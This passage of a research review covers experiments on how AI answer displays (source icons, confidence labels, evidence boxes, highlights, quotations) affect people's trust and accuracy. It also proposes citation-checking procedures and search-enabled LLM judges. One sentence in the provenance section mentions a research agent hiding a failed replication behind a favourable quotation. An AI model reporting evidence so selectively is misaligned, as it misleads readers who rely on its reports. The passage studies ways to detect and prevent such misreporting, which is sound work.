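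Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and then repeated some of the ratings. The table shows the main differences, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is usually considered small.

| Rating | Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers over wrong ones | 0.16 |
| Trust | Right answers over wrong ones | 0.08 |
| Trust | Source icons over a confidence percentage | 0.16 |
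| Overall impression | Source icons over a confidence percentage | 0.18 |
| Overall impression | Source icons over a confidence bubble | 0.20 |
| Enough information to judge accuracy | Sources with a sentence on agreement over a confidence bubble | 0.14 |
| Trust, after learning the truth | Right answers over wrong ones | 1.94 |
| Overall impression, after learning the truth | Right answers over wrong ones | 2.40 |

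The type of label explained only about 0.2% to 0.4% of the variation in the first set of ratings. Source icons did slightly better than some confidence displays, but they didn't raise trust significantly compared with no label. Topic mattered more, and people were most sceptical of the medical answers. Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer had a significant effect on trust or overall impression.

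Source labels showed no sign of helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. A useful label would widen the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers, and the researchers report no such effect for source icons. They tested for this in the four displays that expressed high or low confidence, including the one with sources, and found no significant effect on perceived accuracy. People rated answers marked as high confidence 0.15 points more accurate than those marked as low confidence, which is about how much higher they rated right answers than wrong ones.

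However, the experiment could test only first impressions. The screenshots were static, so nobody could open a source and find the mistake.

### Evidence on the same page

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants judged eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict of true or false and showed how certain it was as a percentage. Two groups also saw a written explanation. Participants could open two boxes to read the documents behind the verdict without leaving the page. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

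Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants without a written explanation were the most likely to open everything (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups), so explanations may replace some checking.

*When Should I Trust This?* cites this experiment as an indication that dropdowns can increase engagement with sources. The rate is much higher than for Theta's links, but Warren and colleagues had no group that received links, so the increase is inferred by comparing studies with different tasks. People can also open ordinary links often in some settings. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched over a video call as 16 people used ChatGPT and thought aloud. The participants checked sources in 30 of the 47 cases (64%) where ChatGPT supplied them.

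It is also unclear whether the boxes made people more accurate. Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, a much wider gap than with Theta, but no group worked without the documents to provide a baseline. Participants could also choose "do more research" whenever they were unsure, and did so for about a quarter of the correct verdicts.

The boxes left out the names of the sources because the researchers didn't want familiar names to sway people. Some participants instead took statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable. A display that shows only a passage can therefore make it easier to check whether the passage supports the answer, but harder to judge the source.

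### Whether easier checking lowers scrutiny

The main objection to these displays is that people may trust an answer more without examining it more closely. The clearest evidence comes from *HoT* (2025), in which a model highlighted the key facts in a question and added matching highlights where its answer relied on them. Sixty-three students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, some with highlights and some without.

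| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
| Correct answers judged correctly | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 72.2% | 54.8% |

Students worked about 25% faster with highlights but missed many more errors. The evidence that highlights reduced accuracy on wrong answers is stronger than the evidence that they improved it on correct ones. If the two groups were about the same size, the drop is roughly 2.6 standard errors and the gain is less than one.

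The researchers argue that highlights would still improve accuracy overall, because AI answers are right more often than wrong. If c is the share of answers that are correct, that holds when:

5.7 × c > 17.4 × (1 − c)

Highlights would therefore help overall if more than about 75% of the answers were correct. But that threshold applies only if rejecting a good answer is as bad as accepting a bad one. For a drug dose, accepting a bad answer could do far more harm.

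These highlights pointed back to the question and offered no outside evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested displays that included such evidence. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The raters were split into ten groups of about 72, and each group saw different parts of this output or none of it. The main comparison used 280 sentences for which the assistant had low confidence in its verdict.

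Raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time. With search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, they were right 73.3% of the time. On sentences the assistant had judged correctly, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% with this evidence. On sentences it had misjudged, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong, these raters did significantly worse than those working alone. Another group saw an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it was inaccurate, a simple version of the debate that the WebGPT and GopherCite teams had proposed. Seeing both arguments caused no significant overreliance, but it didn't help raters either.

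The gain from quotations is uncertain. Jain and colleagues tested nine displays against no assistance, and only the quotation display significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). With nine comparisons, one such result could well be due to chance. In a later round with more practised raters, quotations gave no significant benefit, and the version with verdicts and confidence levels lowered accuracy.

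The researchers also combined the AI's ratings, used where its confidence was high, with a majority vote of raters on the remaining sentences. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences. Adding unassisted raters raised accuracy to 89.3%, and adding raters with quotations raised it to 91.3%. Practice may explain part of the higher figure with quotations, since those raters worked later and could have taken part before. In a repeat test with practised raters, accuracy with unassisted raters was 90.3%.

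These results suggest that the objection applies most to displays that present the AI's interpretation of the evidence. People can use a quotation to reach a different conclusion from the AI's, but a verdict or a highlight mostly directs them towards the AI's conclusion. No experiment here compared the two kinds of display on the same answers and sources, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

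These experiments also did not deliberately give people misleading passages, which matter most for cited answers. Researchers could test this by pairing wrong answers with three kinds of source: one that contradicts the answer, one on the right topic that lacks the claim, and one with a sentence that seems to support the answer out of context. Half of the participants would see the key passage beside the answer, and the rest would get a link. Showing the passage should help people spot the wrong answer with the first two kinds of source, but with the third it could make the answer more persuasive than a link would.

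### Separating usefulness from support

Developers can require raters to check citations. Hou and colleagues point out that many projects never tell raters how to weigh citations, and that even experts may judge them carelessly. They propose clear rules for judging citations and tools that show the key passages. The DeepMind experiment offers some support for showing passages to inexperienced raters.

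GopherCite's raters saw quotations without the rest of the page. A better display might open the page at the relevant passage. Raters could then notice if the claim is withdrawn in the next paragraph, and would still be quicker than if they searched the whole page.

Developers could also collect separate scores for how useful an answer is and how well its sources support it. One group of raters would judge the text with its citations hidden, as in the first step of the 2023 audit. Another group would only compare each statement with its source, without rating the whole answer. Polished writing would then be less likely to affect the support score, and a long list of citations couldn't raise the usefulness score.

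Suppose two answers about the Port Velmar lighthouse receive these scores:

| | Usefulness (out of 5) | Statements supported |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4.6 | 5 of 10 |
| Answer B | 4.3 | 9 of 10 |

A single preference vote might record only that answer A won. With a separate score for support, a developer could keep any answer with less than 80% support from winning, or subtract from the reward for each unsupported statement. This works only if the support scores affect the reward, which they did not in WebGPT.

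A third procedure would have raters cast preference votes before and after some of them open the sources, like the test suggested earlier for trust ratings. If 20% of the raters who opened the sources switched their vote and 5% of the others did, opening the sources would have changed about 15% of votes.

Developers could do this for only a sample of votes. At the pace of the 2023 audit, checking two cited answers takes about eight minutes, so checking 10,000 votes would take more than 1,300 hours. Checking a random sample of 500 would take about 67 hours and would be enough to estimate a switching rate of 20% to within about 3.5 percentage points. None of the studies described here has measured how training on separate scores or second votes affects a model.

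### LLM judges that can search

Hou and colleagues also suggest giving LLM judges access to the cited documents. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) report the closest measured result in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They built pairs of long factual answers and planted errors in one answer of each pair. A judge with a search tool split each answer into single facts, rewrote each fact to make sense alone, and searched the web for support. It then used the results to choose the better answer.

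| Judge | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |

The percentages show how often the judge preferred the answer without planted errors. Search added 18 points with the simple prompt but only two with the detailed one, which had the judge write its own answer first, so most of the improvement could have come from a better prompt alone. Both judges with search did better than human annotators, who chose correctly 76.8% of the time when they didn't call a tie. Findeis and colleagues also tested tools for checking code and mathematics, and found that tools improved judgements in many cases but not all.

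The search tool checks whether facts are true, not whether the cited pages support them, so a judge using it could approve a correct answer with irrelevant citations. To judge support, it would have to open the cited pages, where it could also catch faults such as swapped web addresses. The judge could still misread a page, so developers would need to compare its decisions with human ones.

### Making reports easier to audit

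Research agents could also keep better records of where their claims came from. Many already log their searches and the pages they open, but these logs don't show which passage supports which sentence. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose that agents store links between each key claim and the evidence for and against it. The agent would check these links while it writes, instead of leaving that work to readers.

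They give an example of why the type of link between a paper and a claim matters. A search for evidence that a treatment reduces a symptom will return papers that mention both, whether they found that the treatment works, found that it doesn't, or studied something else. If the agent records only that a paper is related to the claim, the reader has to work out whether the paper supports it. If the agent records that one paper supports the claim and two contradict it, the reader can go straight to the conflicting findings. That would also make it harder for an agent to hide a failed replication behind a favourable quotation, provided the agent found the failed study and labelled it correctly.

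Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures for such a system:

- **Provenance coverage:** whether the claims have linked evidence.
- **Provenance soundness:** whether that evidence really supports them.
- **Contradiction transparency:** whether the report shows conflicting evidence.
- **Audit effort:** how much work it takes to check a claim.

This is a proposal for how to design and evaluate agents, not a measured improvement. Audit effort would need to be measured with particular care, because the highlights in *HoT* would count as a success in a test that only timed people. Testers could avoid this by planting known errors in a report and recording how many of the errors people find as well as how long they take.
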